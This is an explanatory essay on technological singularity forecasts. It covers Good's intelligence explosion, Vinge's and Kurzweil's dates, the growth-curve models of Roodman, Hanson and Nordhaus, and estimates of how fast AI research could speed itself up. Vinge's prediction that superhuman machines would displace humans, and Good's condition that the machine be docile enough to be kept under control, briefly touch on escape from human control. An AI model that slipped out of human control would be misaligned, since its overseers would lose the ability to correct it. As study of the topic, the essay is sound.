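# Singularity forecasts and the case for preparing for very fast technological change

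## What a singularity forecast claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or keep up with. A singularity forecast is a claim that such a period is coming, generally within decades, and generally because machines will take over the work of improving machines. People have made such forecasts since the middle of the twentieth century, sometimes with dates. People who believe a forecast may want governments and institutions to prepare, which would take money and attention that people who think it mistaken would rather use elsewhere.

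### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He summarized the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or mentioning intelligent machines, and later writers have printed his paraphrase as a direct quotation. Ulam also noted that von Neumann had foreseen the events leading to the Second World War remarkably well, but then wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

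Seven years later, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The usual word today is superintelligence, which means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He nevertheless favored building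 one, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics in San Diego and wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" to the mechanism Good had described. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, quoted Good's argument but complained that Good had not followed it to its disturbing conclusion, since the machine he described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising things "in thirty years" for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

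He listed four routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence. The links between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades. He suspected that the routes through human enhancement would be easier than AI alone, because they start with a human being, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

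Vinge argued by analogy that there would be a break, not merely more progress. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans, and they would use their speed to create even more intelligent successors in even less time. Vinge wrote that past that point "our models must be discarded".

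Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons compute far more than their colleagues assumed, in which case a brain could be up to ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992. If so, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The world would have some very powerful computers but no runaway progress.

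The American inventor Ray Kurzweil's version reached the largest audience. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their technology, whereas Vinge feared they would be displaced. In questions and answers accompanying the book, Kurzweil put the hardware and software for human-level AI at the end of the 2020s and the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in that one year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He argued that once machines match human ability, they will get access to their own design and improve it in ever quicker cycles, until unenhanced people can no longer follow. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*,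 an attempt to reconstruct how he reached 2045, found that the date rests largely on extrapolating the price of computing hardware, combined with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

### Three claims that share a name

Among them, these writers make three separate claims about "the singularity", and much of the argument about it comes from people attacking one claim while others defend another.

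The acceleration claim is that technological change speeds up according to a regular law. This is Kurzweil's main contribution, and he supported it with a large collection of historical trend data. The explosion claim, which comes from Good, is that machines that improve machines will cause a rapid rise in machine ability. This rise would come from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems develops the next with little or no human help. The horizon claim is that forecasts of a changing society lose their value beyond a certain point, called the prediction horizon. Vinge came to it through his fellow science-fiction writers, who found that their most careful extrapolations ran into what he called "an opaque wall across the future".

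Each of the three claims can be true without the others. If human researchers, with ever better tools, kept doubling the pace of invention every decade, but no machine ever designed its own successor, there would be acceleration without an explosion. Vinge refused to call this a singularity. He wrote that without superhuman minds, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He took von Neumann's remark to be about this sort of ordinary progress.

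An intelligence explosion does not depend on a historical law of technological progress. Even if technology had advanced in fits and starts for centuries, or had been slowing down, Good's reasoning would still apply once somebody built a machine better than people at designing machines. An explosion also need not make the future unpredictable. If the builders of a superintelligence had succeeded in fixing its goals, an observer who knew those goals could predict quite a lot about what it would do, even without understanding how it would do it.

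The horizon claim is in one respect the oldest of the three, because forecasts can fail for reasons unrelated to the speed of change. *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from the futurist group Transpolitica, describes an 1873 essay in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", where an influence too small to measure decides a large outcome. His examples include a spark that sets a forest alight and a small word that starts a war. Prediction fails at such points whatever the level of technology.

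### Doubling times, and growth that runs out of calendar

Kurzweil traced the word "singularity" to mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity exceeds every finite limit, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks towards zero. Whether technology could do anything comparable depends on how its doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double) changes over time.

If the doubling time stays the same, growth is exponential. A quantity that doubles every 10 years, growing about 7.2 per cent a year, is 1,024 times its original size after a century and about a million times after two. It never becomes infinite, and no year stands out from the years around it.

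In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings finish at years 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, always before year 20. After *n* doublings the elapsed time is 20 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, so the size at year *t*, as a multiple of the starting size, follows the curve 20/(20 − *t*). This is the 1/*x* curve again, with *x* as the share of the 20 years still left. The tenth doubling finishes about a week before the end of year 20, and the twentieth about ten minutes before.

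A shrinking doubling time does not always have this result. If successive doublings take 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 years and so on, each is shorter than the last, but their sum grows without bound, so there is no date by which all of them have happened.

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Years elapsed, every doubling takes 10 years | Years elapsed, doublings take 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 ... | Years elapsed, doublings take 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 ... |
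|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | 20.8 | 18.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 29.3 | 19.98 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 200 | 36.0 | 19.99998 |

Kurzweil's best-known rule, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, matches the column with the constant doubling time. He used it to estimate that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He saw "double" exponential growth in the price-performance of computers, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as in the column with 3.3 and 2.5. Neither pattern ever reaches infinity, and Kurzweil said that growth rates would remain finite, though steep enough to look vertical to an unenhanced person. His singularity, which he dates to 2045, is the point at which human beings can no longer keep up, and no equation breaks down then.

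The halving pattern results if each generation of machines doubles the ability of the last in half the time. Vinge's "still-shorter time scale" fits both this pattern and the milder one. Good's argument does not distinguish between them either, because it establishes that better machines could follow one another but not how long each would take. No physical quantity can follow the 1/*x* curve all the way, because materials, energy or some other limit would stop it before year 20. The date in such a formula is therefore best read as the latest time by which the formula must have stopped being true.

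### Dates and the prediction horizon

Putting a date on a singularity is hard to reconcile with the horizon claim. Extrapolating a trend means assuming that whatever produced it will keep working as before. In Kurzweil's case, that means the chip makers, investors and researchers behind the falling price of computing. But he also expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then surpass it. If smarter-than-human machines make the old models useless, the extrapolation loses its justification about fifteen years before 2045.

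Kurzweil replied with two comparisons to physics. No one can predict the path of a single molecule, but a gas as a whole behaves very regularly, and he argued that the overall progress of information technology is likewise predictable while individual projects are not. He also pointed out that physicists draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole even though nobody can see past its event horizon. Both comparisons rely on physical theories that have survived extensive testing. No theory of society has a similar record, and none has been tested on a society containing superintelligence.

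This problem affects Vinge's forecast less, because he extended the hardware trend only to the arrival of superhuman intelligence and admitted that he had only analogies for what came afterwards. A forecaster can coherently date the point where prediction becomes difficult without describing what lies beyond it. The Transpolitica chapter prefers probabilities to a single year even for that point, because the shrinking of transistors has slowed, software does not improve along a smooth curve, a single discovery can release a burst of progress (as happened with neural networks around 2012), and all of this depends on a stable society.

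It nevertheless concludes that there is "no time to lose", and defends this with a thought experiment in which a terrorist has wired a nuclear bomb to a radioactive trigger. The result will clearly be terrible, even though nobody can predict when the bomb will go off. The example shows that urgency is compatible with uncertainty about timing, but it depends on everyone knowing what a nuclear bomb does. Under a complete prediction horizon, nobody would know even that much, and there would be no grounds for thinking one preparation better than another, or better than none. Anyone who recommends preparing therefore has to hold a weaker version, in which the details are unpredictable but some broad features of the change, or at least of the years leading up to it, can be forecast.

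### What someone deciding has to settle

People who have thought about such forecasts tend to take one of four positions on preparing. Some, including Kurzweil, want to prepare now. Despite his optimism, he called for giving protective systems higher priority and proposed a crash programme against engineered viruses. Others expect the change but doubt that preparation will help. Vinge came close to this view because he thought competition made prevention impossible, though he allowed that people might influence the initial conditions. A third group doubts that the change is coming. A fourth thinks the harms technology is already causing should come first, whatever the distant prospects.

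Choosing among these positions means answering several questions in order, because an early answer can make a later question irrelevant or much more urgent.

1. Has technological change in fact been speeding up, and by what measure?
2. Could AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement, or would each step become harder as fast as the machines become better?
3. If a fast transition is possible, how soon could it come?
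4. Does a forecast this uncertain justify spending anything on preparation?
5. How should money and attention be divided between that preparation and harms already happening?
6. What happened when people tried to prepare for earlier technologies before their effects were clear?
7. Which preparations have to begin well in advance, and which are worth having even if the forecast is wrong?
8. What observations should trigger stronger measures, and who should agree on them beforehand?

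## Checking whether technological change has been speeding up

There is no unit for technological change as a whole, so people who want to know whether it has been speeding up have to measure a proxy. The answer depends a good deal on which proxy they choose. Futurists have used lists of important events and the price of computing. Economists have mostly used the total output of the world economy, which they have estimated very roughly as far back as the Stone Age.

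### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage produces better tools for making the next, so the pace keeps rising. The first steps of life took billions of years. During the Cambrian explosion, major changes in animal life took tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* developed in hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by 1000 CE a major technological change took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years.

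His strongest evidence is the price of computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. The computing speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of this record. Before integrated circuits, the machines used separate transistors, vacuum tubes, relays and electromechanical parts.

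Kurzweil explains the curve with a small model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. These two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He gets the upward bend by assuming that spending on computing, *N*, also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate of *W* proportional to *N*. In his model, therefore, the acceleration comes entirely from increased spending, and if spending levelled off, the doubling time would stop shrinking.

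Critics often reply that no technology improves for ever. A single technology generally follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then growing rapidly, then levelling off as engineers run into its limits. Early on, an S-curve is hard to distinguish from exponential growth. At a tenth of its final height, a standard (logistic) S-curve is only 10 per cent below the exponential it started on. Kurzweil accepts this. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out, as had already happened four times in computing. Overall growth can then remain exponential even though each technology levels off.

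A series of S-curves can also make up one larger S-curve. Theodore Modis, a forecaster known for his work on S-curves, has argued that technological innovation as a whole stopped speeding up and was already slowing by the late 2010s. Four successful handovers in one industry are some evidence that a fifth will follow, but they don't show how many more there will be. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) points out that chip manufacturers adopted Moore's law as their road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it, which helps explain the law's regularity.

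The evidence that progress is speeding up is weaker for technology in general than for computing. Kurzweil supports the broader claim with similar curves for DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications, the number of internet hosts and the shrinking of components. Extrapolating such curves has sometimes worked well. Critics of the human genome project calculated from early scanning speeds that it would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. However, these are all information technologies or closely related to them, and many improve partly because chips do. Some other technologies have not followed such curves, including passenger aircraft, which fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

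Nordmann, a philosopher of science, gives an example of the mistakes people can make when they apply a growth curve from one field to another. In 2002, a person could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 the rate was 40 bits a minute. Enthusiasts concluded that these interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. They overlooked how hard a user has to concentrate to send each bit. That effort made the procedure much more tiring than talking, and faster electronics would not reduce it.

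### Lists of milestones

People who compile lists of milestones know far more about recent events than about old ones, and cannot yet tell which recent ones will matter. If important inventions had arrived at a constant rate throughout history, and a compiler's chance of listing each one were inversely proportional to its age, the list would contain as many inventions from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, or from 1,000 to 10,000. On a chart with logarithmic scales, this would look like perfect acceleration leading up to the compiler's lifetime, and a compiler with the same bias in 1700 would have found acceleration leading up to 1700.

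Technological change clearly sped up between the first stone tools and the steam engine. But a list compiled in this way would show acceleration even if none had happened, so it adds little to what people already believed.

Nordmann uses his own list to argue that technological change has not been speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent over those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. He had mainly seen the spread of computers, along with the contraceptive pill and a few moon landings that led to little.

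Nordmann measures how much inventions changed people's lives, while Kurzweil measures what machines can do for a given price. They could both be right, because a million times more computing power need not save as many children as a vaccine. But Nordmann's choice of inventions is as open to hindsight bias as any other. One reader answered him with a very long list of changes since about 1957, including pacemakers, MRI scanners, container shipping and email. Later generations also could not have matched the fall in child mortality, the only figure in his comparison, because only a fifth of the deaths were left to prevent.

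### The long-run growth equation

Using world output to measure technological change avoids having to decide which inventions count, but output can also grow for other reasons. Nordmann attributes its steep rise since about 1750 to capitalism, and objects that new markets and a finer division of labour are not technological progress. Still, output is the only measure that anyone has tried to extend over ten thousand years or more.

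Most of the argument about it concerns one equation:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Here *y* is the size of the economy, or of the population, and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, which is a·y^b. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is always *a*, and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, the growth rate rises as *y* gets larger. The usual economic explanation is that more people have more ideas, which everyone can then use. Those ideas raise output, which supports a larger population.

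When *b* is not zero, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

where y₀ is the size at the start. If *b* is above zero, the bracket shrinks at a steady rate and reaches zero after 1/(b·g) years, where *g* is the growth rate at the start. Raising zero to a negative power means dividing by zero, so *y* becomes infinite on that date. In terms of doubling times, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. With *b* = 1 this is the halving pattern behind the 1/*x* curve, and with *b* = 0.55 each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last. Any *b* above zero makes this ratio smaller than one, and infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time.

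In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this equation to 2,000 years of world population and calculated from it that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). A finite planet cannot hold infinitely many people, so the equation had to fail before then, and it did because women began to have fewer children. The worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, and by 2020 population was growing by only about 1 per cent a year.

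Like the end of the 1/*x* curve, such a date only limits how long the equation can hold, and mathematics alone is not enough to predict what will happen instead. Growth might become very fast but stay finite, it might slow down, as population growth did, or the whole system might collapse.

### Two fits to very long histories

The economist Robin Hanson reached a dramatic forecast without using that equation. Hanson (2000) asked whether a much longer growth record could justify US share prices, which looked too high given the previous century's growth. He modelled world output over two million years as a sum of exponential curves with different growth rates. All the curves are present from the beginning, but a fast-growing one that starts tiny takes a long time to overtake a slow-growing one that starts large.

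In Hanson's model, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialized. The doubling time fell by a factor of nearly 280 at the first transition and 60 at the second. A third fall in that range would bring it to between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggested that the next doubling time might be days or weeks. However, he was extrapolating from two transitions, and his model contains nothing that would cause a third.

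Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to the growth equation and added random shocks. In his model, a plague or a change in climate could delay an invention by centuries, and the delay would affect all later growth. He estimated which values of the constants made recorded history most likely, then simulated thousands of alternative histories to see how unusual the real one was.

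For population he relied on a historical atlas, and for income per person on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, which begin in 1 CE. He assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and assumed that income rose along with population between then and 1 CE. The oldest output figures are therefore guesses about population multiplied by an assumed income. He took his error ranges from a climate-research database. They are 1 per cent either way for 2000, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for 1 CE and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

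Roodman's preferred estimate of *b* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which puts it well above zero. Most of the recorded figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions. When the model starts from 2019 output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Changing the data moves the date surprisingly little.

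| Data used in Roodman's fit | Estimate of *b* | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with uncertain older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with uncertain older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

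The tiny probability holds only if the equation remains true, and Roodman does not believe it will. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than the last two centuries suggest. Output might rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed a natural resource the economy needs.

The equation fits worst in recent decades, the period with the best data. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 per cent a year. With *b* = 0.55 and that growth rate, the formula 1/(b·g) puts infinite output about 50 years away. The preferred fit gives a much earlier date because its curve implies growth of about 7 per cent in 2020, nearly twice the actual rate. Roodman acknowledges that his model does not match the steady growth of recent decades well. It also fits the Industrial Revolution poorly, because output then grew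 faster than the model predicted. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave a probability of about 0.1 that output would be as high as it was in 1820.

### One long trend or a single break

Much of this literature builds on a population series that the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993. As far as Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the series' values for 10,000 to 400 BCE derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. A curve that fits such figures closely may only reflect an earlier author's assumptions about how populations grow.

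Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data that stop in 1700, before the Industrial Revolution. His estimate of *b* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are consistent with constant exponential growth (*b* = 0), but also with values almost as high as Roodman's 0.55. He did not put much weight on the result, because bad data are weak evidence against a trend as well as for one.

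His alternative is that growth changed once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, with no long trend leading up to it. Farming societies ran on muscle, wood and wind. Nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, and hardly anyone did organized research. All this changed within a few centuries. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, which made it worth inventing machines that burned coal and saved labour. If Allen is right, growth need not have been accelerating for thousands of years beforehand, and there is no particular reason to expect another acceleration. DeLong (2013) goes further in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agreeing with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century. He thinks people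 may never again see such a profound change so quickly.

In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data and showed how much depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same growth rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. The roughly 4 million people implied by Roodman's figures for 10,000 BCE would have become 52 billion by 1 CE, so growth must have been much slower in the earlier period. But if the estimate for 1 CE is wrong by half, and population only doubled by 1500, the multiple falls to about 100, which is quite believable. An error well within the accepted range would therefore remove the evidence that growth sped up between the arrival of farming and the centuries before industrialization.

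Christiano nevertheless thought gradual, irregular acceleration was more likely. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are more reliable. A model made of several separate exponentials also has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern after 1500, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had boosted population at that time. By the end they were not very far apart. Garfinkel called the two accounts at least comparably plausible, and Christiano said that extrapolating from history had left him at "maybe, maybe not" on whether a takeoff was coming soon.

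The early data probably can't support a stronger conclusion than this. Accepting a single break also does little to rule out a future acceleration, because knowing only that growth jumped once or twice before gives no strong reason to think it could never do so again. Roodman noted in the same discussion that Hanson's model also consists of separate episodes, and that it led Hanson to expect very large changes within a century.

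### Evidence of slowing

Recent data are far better, and they show no acceleration in the richest countries. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) describes growth in output per person in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. In the United States it has averaged about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, according to Roodman, while population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, so total output has tended to grow more slowly. Christiano, who expects acceleration to resume eventually, acknowledged in 2020 that growth had been slowing for forty years.

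Maintaining constant growth has also required more and more researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared the pace of improvement in several fields with the number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their figures for the whole US economy imply that each time the level of technology doubles, the research needed for a further 1 per cent improvement grows nearly ninefold. Kurzweil's price curve is compatible with this, since his model already includes a growing budget. But an industry cannot keep multiplying its researchers by 18 every few decades if the population stops growing.

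Growth can be faster than exponential even if research gets harder as technology advances. In Roodman's example, population, capital, education and technology all grow out of total output. Rising output funds more research, which can more than make up for the added difficulty. Growth in his example could still be faster than exponential unless research became about 1,000 times harder with each doubling of technology. Bloom and colleagues' methods, adapted to his model, suggest it becomes about 16 times harder. The falling productivity of researchers is therefore a strong argument against acceleration only where growing output no longer leads to matching growth in research.

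In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested the idea of a singularity more directly. He built a growth model in which ever cheaper information can cause growth to accelerate without limit. Whether it does depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour. If a restaurant still needs cooks no matter how cheap computers become, the number of cooks will limit how many meals it can serve.

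Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far buyers shift towards an input when it becomes cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 2, businesses buy so much more computing that their spending on it doubles relative to their other spending. If it is 0.5, that relative spending falls by about 30 per cent, and computing matters less to the economy as it gets cheaper. Only an elasticity above 1 would allow cheap information to take over more and more of production. In that case, the share of spending that goes to information should rise, more income should go to the owners of capital as machines replace workers, and productivity growth should eventually accelerate.

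Nordhaus ran several tests of whether the economy was approaching that point and concluded that the singularity was not near. The steady growth per person that Davidson describes supports his conclusion. These tests are better than extending a curve because they check for the effects that a particular cause should have. But they can only measure how well the computers of the time replaced other inputs. If a later machine could do most of a researcher's job, the elasticity would change, and the earlier measurements would not have predicted that.

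### Why the record needs a mechanism

A change in how population responds to output may explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For most of history, higher output led to more people, who produced more ideas. In the industrial era, families had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to more people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post by one of his colleagues, points out that when ideas become harder to find, an economy needs an exponentially growing population just to keep its growth rate constant. This would explain why the growth rate has not risen since 1880. In the same models, growth becomes faster than exponential if extra output once again leads to more workers.

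AI that could do research would be one way to restore the link between output and the number of researchers, since a company can spend its profits on more computers far more quickly than a society can raise and educate more scientists. Anyone who extends Roodman's curve to the 2040s is in effect assuming that something will restore this link, while anyone who extends 2 per cent growth for another century is assuming that nothing will. The historical data cannot show which assumption is right, because the link was weak or missing for most of the period in which the data are good.

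## Checking whether AI research could speed itself up

Even if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, progress might not keep accelerating. That would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next and how quickly further improvements became harder to find.

### From better machines to an explosion

Part of Good's argument is true by definition, since a machine better than people at every intellectual activity must also be better at designing machines. Good added that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which doesn't follow. Suppose the first such machine designs one that is 10 per cent better than itself, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is as much as 22 per cent better than the first.

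The philosopher David Chalmers made the reasoning more explicit in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as humans.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is, superintelligence will follow soon after. Chalmers meant a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

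Each of his premises assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The argument depends most on the third premise, which covers by far the largest increase in intelligence. Chalmers supported it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If that is true, a machine 10 per cent better than its designer can make another improvement of at least 10 per cent, and 73 such generations give a thousandfold increase. The thesis fails at the second step of the shrinking sequence above.

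Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to the computer. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. These criticisms leave the thesis without support, though they don't show that it is false.

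Many technologies help a little with their own improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox working on the next copier. This effect was far too weak to cause explosive progress in photocopying.

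### How one doubling changes the next

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple example to show when AI research would speed itself up. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The break-even point is four papers, twice as many as before, because the doubling then takes two months again.

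The general version uses the returns to research, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If efficiency grows as cumulative effort to the power *r*, the effect of one doubling on the next follows in three steps:

- To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply all the research ever done by 2^(1/r).
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
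- Twice as many AI researchers are now doing it, so the time required changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

This is the growth equation that Roodman fitted to world output, with *b* equal to 1 − 1/r. Any *r* above 1 gives a positive *b*, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

In the table, the first doubling takes 6 months. The table includes an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) takes this estimate from earlier work by Davidson and Tom Houlden.

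| *r* | Factor | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 6, 17, 48 | about 9,000 years | no limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | about 27 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | about 38 months | about 55 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 6, 3.6, 2.2 | about 15 months | about 15 months |

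The calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research, that the stock of chips stays fixed, that nothing else delays the work and that there is no physical limit. It also assumes that ten times as many researchers finish a job in a tenth of the time. In reality, *r* would have to fall before the 55 months were up, as software approached the best that the chips could run.

Progress could still be fast for a while with *r* below 1. Eth and Davidson expect automation itself to shorten the doubling time before the loop has further effect, because companies could run so many AI researchers at once. In their illustration, the first doubling takes one month. If *r* were 0.7, efficiency would then grow about 30-fold in the first ten months, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

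*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a "reproduction number", like the number of people each infected person infects. When this number is above 1, each improvement causes enough further improvement to keep the process growing. Raising researchers' initial productivity can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress alone does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

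### What the estimates of *r* rest on

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research, before AI takes over that work. They compare how many times efficiency has doubled with how many times cumulative research has doubled. Eth and Davidson collected the following estimates, all but the last from the research organization Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Main weakness as a guide to AI research |
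|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Counts published authors as a measure of research effort |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use modern machine learning |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not computing power |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Distant from modern AI |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | Distant from modern AI |
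| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Infers research effort from US programming jobs and degrees |

The image-recognition figure measures the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one. Eth and Davidson argue that the two costs tend to fall at similar rates. They then raise their estimate of *r*, perhaps doubling it for techniques applied after the main training and doubling it again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing, and it would not grow with fixed hardware.

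All three adjustments are judgements, and they matter more than the measurements. With the cut for fixed hardware but neither of the increases, the image-recognition estimate falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Eth and Davidson give a software-driven explosion a probability of 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

Newer data leave *r* about as uncertain as before. *r* should roughly equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of both. If efficiency triples every year while the staff of AI companies grows two- to threefold, *r* is between 1.0 and 1.6. If growth in AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, is the better measure of research effort, *r* is about 0.9. Another estimate is that efficiency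 grows tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2 or higher by either measure. The value of *r* depends on whether ideas or computing power produced the past gains.

### Loops through chips and factories

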